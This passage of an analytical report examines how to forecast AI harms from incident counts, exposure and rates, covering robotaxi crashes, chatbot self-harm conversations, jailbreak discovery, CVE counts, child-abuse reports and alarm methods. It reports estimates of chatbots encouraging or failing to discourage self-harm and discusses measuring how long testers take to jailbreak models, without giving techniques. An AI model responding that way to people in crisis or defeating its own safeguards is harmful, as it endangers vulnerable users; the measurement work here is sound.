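Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models can't determine the phase from AIID data alone, but that informed people can. Their evidence is their own reading of the AIID's reports. They left out Teslas, focused on California, and identified three main turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say this reading identified two of the most important changes in the official data, although the nearest official change points came six months before Cruise's arrival and two months before its exit.

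The test was not blind, because the same people had already analysed the official reports and didn't convene a separate panel. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of miles determines the number of incidents, which is partly what the test should have established. A fairer test would give the AIID's reports to experts who haven't seen the official data and record their answers before showing them that data.

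Adding mileage helped only a little. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID listed 39 incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles. The count was flat and the rate fell slightly, but a trend that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. The mileage also covers only California, though some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

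### Chatbots and self-harm

For chatbots, researchers have to estimate the exposure as well as the harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

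They reached these figures in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in missing months with straight lines.
2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%, and assumed that 18% of users were American. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
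3. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to every chatbot in every month.
4. Using OpenAI's tests of its models, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The first three steps determine the totals but hardly affect the harmful share, because an error in the number of relevant conversations changes harm and exposure by the same proportion. The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI tested them on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. If all the percentages in the fourth step were ten times too high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the harmful share would still have fallen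 by almost half.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved when ChatGPT did. If those chatbots had stayed at 60%, the harmful share for 2025 would have been about 43%, and the total more than 5 million.

The yearly totals also hide a rise and fall. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to more than 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots by then as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

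They call a harm "mitigating" if exposure is growing and harm per unit of exposure is falling, and "escalating" if harm per unit of exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling. To allow for uncertainty, they assumed each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many possible values. The result was 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

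These percentages include a deliberate discount for doubt about the direction of each trend. Without the discount, the same inputs give about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. A better simulation would vary the share of undesirable responses directly, since that share is the main source of doubt.

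### Choosing a denominator

A good denominator measures the opportunities for a particular harm, covers the same people and places as the harm count, and doesn't depend on news coverage. Miles work well for collisions, but not for every question about robotaxis. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty car can hit a pedestrian, so miles suit that risk. Rides are better for measuring injuries to passengers, because adding empty miles would lower the rate per mile without making any passenger safer.

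Deepfake use has no direct measure like the miles on a car's odometer, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every two years. But stars don't measure whether someone used a tool or how often. People who use a tool heavily may not star it, and those who make deepfakes with a commercial app may never visit GitHub.

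Deepfake incidents in the AIID were more frequent from February to September 2025 than in any earlier period that Abraham and colleagues identified. But after they adjusted for stars and media attention, the risk was close to its long-run average. They leave open whether deepfake tools had become less harmful per use or stars had simply grown faster than incidents.

Rates are even harder to calculate for deliberate attacks, because criminals don't report how often they try and victims may not notice a failed attempt. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks. In one industry dataset, breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most cases the dataset didn't include the firm's size. With no usable trend in breaches and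 no count of attempts, they left the question unclassifiable.

They did the same for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. The number of people online is easy to find (about 96% of US adults), but it has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it would make any increase in scam attempts look like an increase in the danger of each attempt.

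### When the total matters more

When use grows faster than the rate of harm falls, more people are harmed. If the self-harm estimates are right, chatbots responded badly to 1.6 million more conversations in 2025 than in 2024, even though the average conversation was safer. A company in a fast-growing market also has a reason to publicise its rate instead of its total. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a "mitigating" harm can be large and growing, and advise readers to look at the totals as well.

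Totals can mislead too, because they leave out the harm that would have happened anyway. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more injury crashes. Robotaxis prevented that many only if every mile they drove replaced a human-driven one. If half their miles were empty and replaced no human driving, they would have driven two miles for each human mile replaced. That works out to 1.34 injury crashes per million human miles replaced, still far below the human rate of 3.77. For chatbots, nobody knows how many users would otherwise have called a helpline, talked to a friend or told no one.

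| Decision | Figure needed |
|---|---|
| How many crisis counsellors to employ | Total harm |
| How many editors an incident database needs | Recorded count |
| Whether a new chatbot is safer than the old one | Harm per relevant conversation |
| What to charge for insuring a robotaxi | Claims per mile and expected miles |
| Whether robotaxis should replace human drivers | Both crash rates and the miles replaced |

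Insurers need both the count of harms and the amount of exposure because they charge for future driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's published mileage as its measure of exposure. It cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims per mile than the overall driving population.

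An average rate can also hide a danger in particular conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California removed Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo's low average rate didn't prevent the removal, and the company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Dangerous errors per trip through a construction zone would be a more relevant measure.

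### Forecasting exposure and harm separately

Forecasting use and the harmful share separately can give a very different answer from extending the trend in the total. Harmful self-harm conversations rose by two thirds in 2025, and another rise of that size would bring 6.7 million in 2026. But if chatbot use stayed at its December 2025 level, there would be about 19 million relevant conversations in 2026. If 8% of those were harmful, the total would be 1.5 million. If the harmful share were still 60% for other companies' chatbots, the total would be about 5.2 million. This difference gives a forecaster reason to look for evidence about those other chatbots before refining the estimate of user numbers.

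The uncertainties again combine on a log scale. If a forecaster is 95% sure that a quantity is within a factor u of the best estimate, its standard deviation on the log scale is about ln(u)/1.96. When the errors are independent, the variance of the forecast count is roughly

variance = (exposure variance) + (rate variance) + 1/(expected count)

where the last term covers chance variation around the expected count.

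A forecaster can estimate Waymo's injury crashes from July 2026 to June 2027 by multiplying expected mileage by the crash rate. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a forecaster might expect 240 million over the forecast period, give or take a factor of 1.5. The freeway ban and the speed of expansion make this uncertain. If the crash rate is 0.6 per million miles, give or take a factor of 1.3, the expected count is 144. Treating both factors as 95% ranges, the variances on a log scale are 0.043 for mileage, 0.018 for the crash rate and 0.007 for Poisson variation. Their sum, 0.068, gives a 95% interval of about 86 to 240 crashes. A Poisson forecast with the same mean would have a 95% interval of only about 121 to 168.

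Mileage contributes 63% of the variance in this example, so learning about Waymo's expansion plans would improve the forecast more than studying its past crashes. The errors in mileage and crash rate may also be correlated, since faster expansion could take the cars onto unfamiliar roads where they crash more often. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the interval to about 79 to 264.

Forecasting the AIID's count also requires the third factor, the share of these crashes that the database records. Suppose that share is 8%, give or take a factor of 2. The expected count falls to between 11 and 12, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32. Uncertainty about the share recorded contributes 46% of the variance, and chance contributes another 32%. Uncertainty about the crash rate contributes only 7%, so even a count twice as high as expected would be weak evidence that the cars had become more dangerous.

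## Jailbreak discoveries, misuse reports and model releases

Most entries in the AIID and AIM come from news coverage, but forecasters also follow several counts that have other sources. Jailbreak discoveries come from people who go looking for them, misuse reports mostly from companies that check their own systems, and model releases from developers' announcements. A growth rate from one of these series is a poor guide to the others.

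### Jailbreaks per month and hours per jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The number that people find in a month depends on how long they search:

discoveries = hours of searching / hours per discovery

Suppose a company makes its model four times as hard to jailbreak and also starts paying a bounty, a reward for each jailbreak that someone reports. In this invented example, the reward attracts many more searchers:

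| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours of searching a month | 500 | 4,000 |
| Expert hours per discovery | 5 | 20 |
| Discoveries a month | 100 | 200 |

The count doubles even though the model is much harder to break. If the company then cancelled the bounty, the count would fall without any improvement in safety. The manager of the team that reviews submissions needs a forecast of the count, but judging how well the safeguards work requires the hours per discovery.

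The count also depends on which discoveries the organiser treats as the same. If there are 100 possible methods, all equally easy to find, 100 discoveries will include about 63 different methods and 200 will include about 86. A list that merges repeats would therefore grow by 37% when submissions double. The organiser also has to decide whether a method that works on two companies' models is one discovery or two.

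The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of government testing, instead measures how long the institute's testers needed to find "universal" jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), that time rose from minutes to several hours, or roughly 40-fold.

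The testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. A yes/no question about whether they would succeed against the next model would have resolved "yes" each time and shown none of this progress.

The 40-fold figure is a limited guide to other models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection varies between companies, so some models may be much easier to break. The figure also depends on the testers' skill. If practice had made them twice as fast, the safeguards would now take 80 times as long to break for someone whose skill hadn't changed. AI assistants make an hour of expert work a less stable unit, because an expert supervising 50 automated searchers gets far more done in an hour than one working alone. A forecast covering several years should specify the tools and computing budget as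 well as the hours.

The calculation has to include the time spent on failed searches. Suppose three testers succeed after two, four and six hours, and two others give up after 20 hours each. The successful testers took four hours on average, but the team spent 52 hours on three discoveries, or about 17 hours per discovery. A company that published only the four-hour average would make its model look about four times as easy to break as it was.

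A search that finds no jailbreaks is also informative, especially if it is long. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 100 hours, the chance of finding none is 74% in 30 hours and still 5% in 300. So the fact that nobody has broken a model is much weaker evidence that it is hard to break after 30 hours of testing than after 3,000.

### Whether discoveries run out

Forecasts for more than a few months ahead need an assumption about whether flaws get harder to find as developers fix them. In the simplest model, there is a fixed pool of N flaws, and an hour of searching has the same small chance, h, of finding any given one. After H hours, people have found

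N × (1 − e^(−hH))

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 flaws and the first 1,000 hours of searching uncover 200 of them. The next 200 take about 1,290 hours, the 200 after that 1,820, and the fourth 200 take 3,110. With constant effort, discoveries slow from the start. If effort grows fast enough, the monthly count can keep rising until the pool is nearly empty and then collapse. A trend fitted to the rise would not predict the collapse.

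Software security offers a current test, because AI tools now search old code for flaws on a large scale. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research group Cisco Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through that code. It hadn't levelled off by October. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June, then released 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Google's count of disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. The supply of flaws isn't really fixed, since programmers keep writing new code and a better AI model can find flaws that the previous one missed.

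Jailbreaks may be even slower to run out. A software fix usually carries over into later versions, but AI companies regularly replace the whole model, and a new model may have new weaknesses. The institute has been taking longer to find jailbreaks, which suggests that safeguards have improved despite this. But the longer searches don't show that jailbreaks are running out, because the company could have added a better safeguard without fixing the old weaknesses one by one.

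### The record of vulnerability forecasts

Forecasters have more practice with software flaws than with jailbreaks. FIRST (2025) predicted that the public CVE list would gain 45,505 new entries in 2025, with a range from 41,000 to 50,000. Computer Weekly gives FIRST's final count as 49,972, which is 28 below the top of the range.

Other trackers counted fewer CVEs than FIRST for the same year. CVE.ICU has 48,150, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, and Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives 48,185. The difference is under 4%, but it determines whether a rival forecast was right. Bitsight's *Stating the Obvious* gave a 95% probability that the total would be between 48,675 and 58,956, a range that includes FIRST's count but is above the other two.

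The forecasts for 2026 were much less successful:

| When | Forecast for 2026 | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| February | FIRST's median | 59,427 |
| May | Jerry Gamblin's revision | 65,632 |
| June | FIRST's mid-year revision | about 66,000 |
| September | Experts' projection, alongside a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA | 96,000 |

On November 13, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222. CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. With almost seven weeks left, the year's count had already passed every central forecast in the table, including September's.

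FIRST's 90% interval, which ended at 117,673, may also miss the year's total. Zero Day Clock, another tracker, counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months. The difference between that count and CVE.ICU's November figure implies about 530 new entries a day since the end of August. If that pace continues, the year will end near 122,600. The two trackers may count slightly differently, but even 430 entries a day for the rest of the year would take CVE.ICU's total past the top of the interval.

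One miss would not discredit a 90% interval, and the wide interval was far better than a narrow one. FIRST had replaced its old method with one that allows the interval to extend further above the central estimate than below it. If FIRST had kept the proportions of the 2025 range, the upper bound for 2026 would have been about 65,300, and CISA's figures show more than 67,000 entries by late September.

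### Why the vulnerability count rose

In the spring, much of the growth came from changes in who was adding entries to the list. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared January to April with the same months of 2025. Entries from the code-sharing site GitHub rose from 785 to 4,313, partly because its staff were giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already published under its own numbers. Entries from VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, rose from 26 to 837.

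Gamblin found 20,293 entries in those four months, 46% more than the forecast of 13,873. The increases at GitHub and VulnCheck equal about two thirds of the excess. But Gamblin's comparison used a yearly forecast of 43,757, far below FIRST's published median. At the four-month pace, the full year would have about 60,900 entries, so FIRST's published forecast was almost exactly on track at the end of April and went wrong later.

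AI seems to have been the main reason for the later growth. In May, Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at less than 1% of the total. By November, Cornelißen reports, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. The evidence for this is thin. VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to the AI company Anthropic, and the rest of the work is spread among many researchers and firms. Still, a model fitted to past counts could not have predicted GitHub's backlog or the new search tools.

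The danger to users probably grew more slowly than the CVE list. Published flaws rose 105% in the Talos comparison, while additions to CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used rose 37%. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. But VulnCheck says that the exploited share has held steady at about 1.4%. If so, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total. Forecasters still have to choose which count of exploited flaws to use, but all three are closer to actual harm than the CVE total is.

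A rule change can also make a count fall overnight. On October 26, 2026, the open-source project curl began sending low- and medium-severity reports to a public page instead of its private channel. More than 90% of its submissions in recent years had been below high severity. A forecast based on the earlier rate of private reports would therefore have been about ten times too high, even if the number of flaws had stayed the same.

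### Misuse reports and the companies that file them

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, a hotline for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and technology companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, about 22 times the 2024 total.

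Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, about suspected abuse material in data that Amazon had collected to train its models. NCMEC says these reports contained no information that investigators could act on. Amazon told Engadget that it set up this reporting channel in 2024 and warned NCMEC at the time that the reports would lack such information (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

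Many people misread the figure. MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material In AI Training* describes 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as reports of AI-generated material. Amazon filed about 380,000 of them, and Stanford CIS explains that all of Amazon's reports were automatic matches to known images of real victims. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in those six months therefore involved no AI-generated material.

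Leaving out Amazon makes 2025 more informative, with about 400,000 reports. The breakdown of these is still far from a count of AI-generated images:

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user altering or engaging with an abusive file through AI, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| An AI link, but too little information to tell what happened | more than 133,000 |
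| A user uploading a file and trying to generate abuse material with text prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Material in training data, from companies other than Amazon | more than 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

About one AI-linked report in 200 clearly described someone making or holding AI-generated material. Some of the unclear reports probably describe this too, so the true number could be much higher. Companies also miss many AI-generated files. From 2023 to 2025, they labelled just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

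The growth in reports from outside Amazon is uncertain. If none of the 67,000 AI-linked reports in 2024 came from Amazon, reports from other sources grew sixfold. But Amazon and its subsidiaries filed 64,195 reports of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). If all of those were AI-linked, other sources filed fewer than 3,000, and their reports grew more than a hundredfold. The growth was probably much closer to sixfold, since Amazon's total covers every part of its business, but a forecaster would want the 2024 figures by company before extending any trend.

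With one reporter this large, forecasters should estimate Amazon's reports separately from everyone else's. Suppose a forecaster expects 600,000 reports from everyone else next year and thinks Amazon is equally likely to file another 1.1 million or almost none. The mean is 1.15 million, but the total will probably be near 600,000 or 1.7 million. A distribution with a single peak at the mean would put most of its probability on totals the forecaster thinks are unlikely. Finding out whether Amazon plans to scan more training data would improve the forecast more than another year of totals.

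More reports can even be a sign of better practice. Amazon removed the material before training its models, so a company that never checked its data might have trained on such material and would have filed no reports. The number of accounts that AI companies ban for misuse has a similar weakness, because it rises when detection improves or when one offender opens a new account after every ban. Counting operations instead of accounts would reduce the distortion from repeat offenders, but investigators would then have to decide which accounts belong to the same operation.

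Reports to regulators can jump for reasons that are hard to determine. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. Chance can't explain such a rise, but AI's part in it is less certain. Nippon.com describes AI only as a suspected factor in many of the breaches, and a company that discovers a break-in often can't tell what tools the attacker used. A forecaster can reasonably predict the number of breach reports, but a question about "AI-enabled breaches" would need a regulator that investigates and records AI's role.

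### Model releases

New AI models are easier to count than misuse because developers want people to know about them. The main difficulty is deciding which models to include. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 models, but its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models in a much smaller group.

That forecast covers "notable" models, such as those that set a record, attract many citations or have many users. It counts only those that involve a new training run above a certain size, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The first notable model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

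In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable under this definition. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the developer made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted every version separately would list more models from the same releases.

Epoch AI forecast the total by projecting spending on the largest training run, the price of computing, the length of training, the number of notable models and how many of them come close to the largest. It then drew simulated models from the resulting distribution of sizes and counted those above the threshold. There are three scenarios for the number above 10^26 FLOP:

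| Scenario | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 | Implied growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 83% |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 99% |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 88% |

The scenarios project fairly similar growth after 2026, but their starting levels differ eightfold. An accurate count in early 2027 would therefore remove much of the uncertainty about 2030, if investment also stays close to the matching scenario. Epoch AI does not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so a forecaster who needs a predictive distribution has to supply the weights.

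Checking the forecast will take longer than counting press releases, because many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. For an earlier list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well as known large ones, then estimated their training compute. Such estimates can move a model across the threshold months after its release, and some models never get one. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 had an estimate. If the same share applied to the largest models, a recorded count of 30 could mean the true count is about 48. Large models probably attract more attention, so the real gap may be narrower.

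*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Act uses that threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, so the forecast gives regulators an idea of how many they will have to supervise. A regulator could need very different staffing for 306 models than for 103.

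The number of models above a fixed threshold is almost certain to grow rapidly. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, while the number of notable models grows by only 18%. Models that would once have been among the largest become ordinary, so more pass 10^26 FLOP each year. In the same scenario, the median number of models using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030 is 11. The count of more than 200 models above the fixed threshold is useful for planning how to enforce a law that uses one, while the count of 11 is useful for judging how many developers are keeping up with the leader.

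### A question for each series

The first row below is a question about a rate, because hours per jailbreak already accounts for the time spent searching. The other rows are questions about counts, which readers can divide by the denominator shown.

| Series | Unit | What drives the count | Usable denominator | Main distortion | Well-formed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak discoveries | One distinct method against one model | Number of searchers, their tools and the reward | Expert hours, including failed searches | More searching looks like weaker safeguards | How many expert hours per universal jailbreak will the AI Security Institute report by July 1, 2028, for models it first tested in 2027? Void if it publishes no figure. |
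| Software flaws | One CVE entry | AI search tools and the organisations that assign numbers | Hours or computing spent searching | Old flaws receive new numbers | How many CVEs published in 2027 will CVE.ICU show on January 15, 2028? |
| Misuse reports | One report to a named hotline | Detection tools, legal duties and a few large reporters | Files scanned or conversations held, by company | One company can supply most of the total | How many AI-linked reports received in 2027 will NCMEC have published by July 1, 2028, leaving out Amazon's? |
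| Model releases | One new training run | Investment and the price of computing | All notable models released that year | Undisclosed training compute and different rules for versions | How many notable models released in 2027 will Epoch AI list above 10^26 FLOP on April 1, 2028, counting later versions of the same training run once? |

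## Do rate forecasts warn earlier than milestone questions?

A warning is useful if it comes before the harm, someone can act on it, and false alarms are rare enough that people still investigate each alarm. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, a study of COVID-19, counted an alarm as early if it came up to six weeks before an outbreak began and late if it came up to two weeks after. The six-week limit matters because an alarm that sounds all the time would come before every outbreak.

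*Early Detection of Influenza outbreaks in the United States* (2019) turns lead time into a score:

score = 1 − (time from the start of the window to the first alarm) / (length of the window)

If the window is the 16 weeks around the start of an outbreak, an alarm four weeks before the start scores 0.75, one at the start scores 0.5, and a missed outbreak scores 0. The formula doesn't count false alarms outside the window, so a reader also needs to know how often they happen.

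Detecting a rise in incidents after it begins is different from forecasting it beforehand. *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance* explains that detection methods compare the latest count with a threshold, while prediction methods model the outbreaks themselves. A model that only extends past counts can't signal a rise until the first incidents occur, but a forecaster who knows that a company will release a voice-cloning tool in March can warn people in February.

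Outside information of this kind may not help much. *Weather-based prediction of Plasmodium falciparum malaria in epidemic-prone regions of Ethiopia II* used weather and past cases to predict malaria four weeks ahead. The predictions identified when to intervene about as well as ordinary detection did, even though weather affects mosquitoes well before people fall ill.

### An alarm for a doubled rate

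Suppose a database records an average of five incidents of one type a month, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. An analyst investigates whenever a month has 11 or more. At that average, a month has a 1.4% chance of reaching 11, so a false alarm comes about every 73 months. If the rate doubles to 10 a month, the chance rises to 42%, and the first alarm comes after about 2.4 months on average.

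Suppose that one incident in 200 is severe. The chance of at least one severe incident in a year is then 26% at the old rate and 45% at the new one, so the answer to a yes/no question about whether one will happen this year is weak evidence of a doubling. Someone who gave a doubling a 50% chance should raise that to 64% after a "yes" and lower it to 43% after a "no". Seeing 11 or more incidents of any severity in one month should raise it from 50% to 97%.

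This comparison is slightly unfair to milestone questions, because people who forecast them can also look at the monthly counts and could raise their probability of a severe incident from 26% towards 45% as soon as the alarm sounds. The early warning comes from the counts, so either kind of forecast can reflect it. But someone who sees only the probability rise can't tell whether incidents have become more common or forecasters have changed their minds for another reason.

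Reporting delays make the alarm less useful:

| When incidents reach the database | Average time from the doubling to the alarm | Chance that a severe incident comes first |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.4 months | 11% |
| Half in the same month, 30% a month later, 20% two months later | 3.3 months | 15% |
| All after 170 days | 8.0 months | 33% |

The 170-day delay is the average Abraham and colleagues found for self-driving incidents in the AIID. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, so the same alarm could work much better for deepfakes than for cars.

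The table counts incidents by the date they enter the database. *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* describes a national disease alarm that does the same, because using the date of the patient's first sample would require a model of the delays. If the table used event dates without a nowcast, the delays in the second row would leave only about five of a month's 10 incidents visible at the month's end, which would look like the old rate. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence* warns that such delays can postpone or prevent an alarm.

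### The cost of avoiding false alarms

Bursts cause more trouble than moderate delays. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 2, the value that best fitted the AIID's deepfake data, false alarms occur about every 10 months instead of every 73. Raising the threshold from 11 to 18 roughly restores the old frequency, but the alarm then takes 6.7 months to detect a doubling.

A popular rule raises an alarm when a count is three standard deviations above the recent average. Allévius and Höhle (2017) tested it in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* with a baseline of seven past counts. The expected false alarm rate is 0.135%, but the actual rate was 0.68% when counts averaged about 7, and 9.5% when the past counts were cut to about a quarter of their size. Many kinds of AI incident have monthly counts that small, so an alarm for them should use a count distribution rather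 than a bell curve.

Watching many series at once also adds false alarms. MIT's scheme for classifying AI risks has 24 subdomains. If each averaged five incidents a month and had an alarm set at 11, there would be at least one false alarm in 28% of months.

Ordinary growth can set off the alarm as well. If incidents grew by 55% a year, as the AIID's total did in 2025, the average would rise from five a month to 7.75 within a year. The alarm would then sound about every six months, even though everyone had expected the growth. A rate forecast solves this by setting a new threshold for each month, such as the count that incidents have only a 1% chance of exceeding under the forecast. Many European health agencies use the Farrington algorithm, which fits a trend to past counts and sounds an alarm when a new count is above the range it predicts.

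*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes an improved version that leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline. Otherwise, the first weeks of an outbreak would raise the threshold and make the rest of it harder to detect. An AI forecaster who updates the expected rate every month has the same problem, because a steady rise in incidents soon raises the expected rate too.

### Adding up small rises

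A rate can rise without any single month looking unusual. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the counts have been above a reference value:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's count − reference value)

For a rise from 5 incidents a month to 10, a good reference value is (10 − 5)/ln 2, or about 7.2, because a count of that size is equally likely at either rate. Suppose the analyst rounds this to 7, adds each month's count minus 7 to a running total, and investigates when the total reaches 5. Counts of 9, 8 and 10 bring the total to 2, 3 and then 6, so the analyst investigates in the third month, although no month reached 11.

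| | Alarm at 11 in one month | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 73 months | 95 months |
| Average time to catch a rise from 5 to 10 | 2.4 months | 2.3 months |
| Average time to catch a rise from 5 to 7.5 | 7.3 months | 6.0 months |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms and is still slightly faster, with a clearer advantage for the smaller rise. *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* (2022) found a similar pattern when it compared three ways of allocating resources to detect COVID-19 hotspots. To make the comparison fair, each method averaged about 200 periods between false alarms. The average detection delay for the smallest rise ranged from 7.9 to 14.9 periods across the methods. For the largest rise, it was about three periods with all three.

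A CUSUM accumulates errors as well as evidence. If a new editor adds two old incidents to the database every month, a single-month alarm may never go off, but the running total will probably reach its limit eventually.

### Four claims behind the case for rates

People who want early warning of severe harm from incident counts have to believe four things:

- Recorded counts rise when the true number of incidents rises.
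- Frequent minor incidents share causes with rare severe ones.
- The rise becomes visible before the severe harm happens.
- Someone can respond.

Someone who gives each claim an independent 80% chance should give only a 41% chance to all four.

### Recorded counts and real frequency

The AIID's monthly counts of self-driving incidents barely tracked California's official crash reports, so the first claim fails for at least one important series. Disease surveillance has the same weakness. During a 2011 outbreak of a dangerous *E. coli* strain in Germany, reported cases of campylobacter, a different gut infection, also rose. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* attributes the rise to doctors testing more patients and suggests that the infection had not become more common. Nobody could correct for this properly, because Germany recorded positive tests but not the total number of tests.

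Incident counts are better for prompting an investigation than for reassuring people that nothing has changed. A false alarm is often quick to check. An analyst can read 11 new entries in an afternoon and find out whether most of them describe old events or a single lawsuit. A rise in incidents that never reaches the database is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

### Whether minor incidents predict severe ones

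In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing minor accidents would reduce deaths by the same proportion. Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that the ratio doesn't show that minor and major accidents have the same causes. For example, preventing falls on the stairs may not make an explosion less likely.

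The oil company BP made this mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. BP had good data on frequent accidents, but those data didn't measure that risk.

Nuclear regulators look instead at how close each event came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies "precursors", events that could have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong, and estimates how likely that damage was. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. Eighteen months later, the same combination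 of valve failure and operator error melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

The same approach could give AI incidents different weights. In this invented example, a database records 100 deepfake adverts a month and two cases in which an AI agent disrupts a power grid:

| | Incidents a month | Chance that each becomes a disaster | Expected disasters a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake adverts | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
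| Power grid disruptions | 2 | 1 in 500 | 0.004 |

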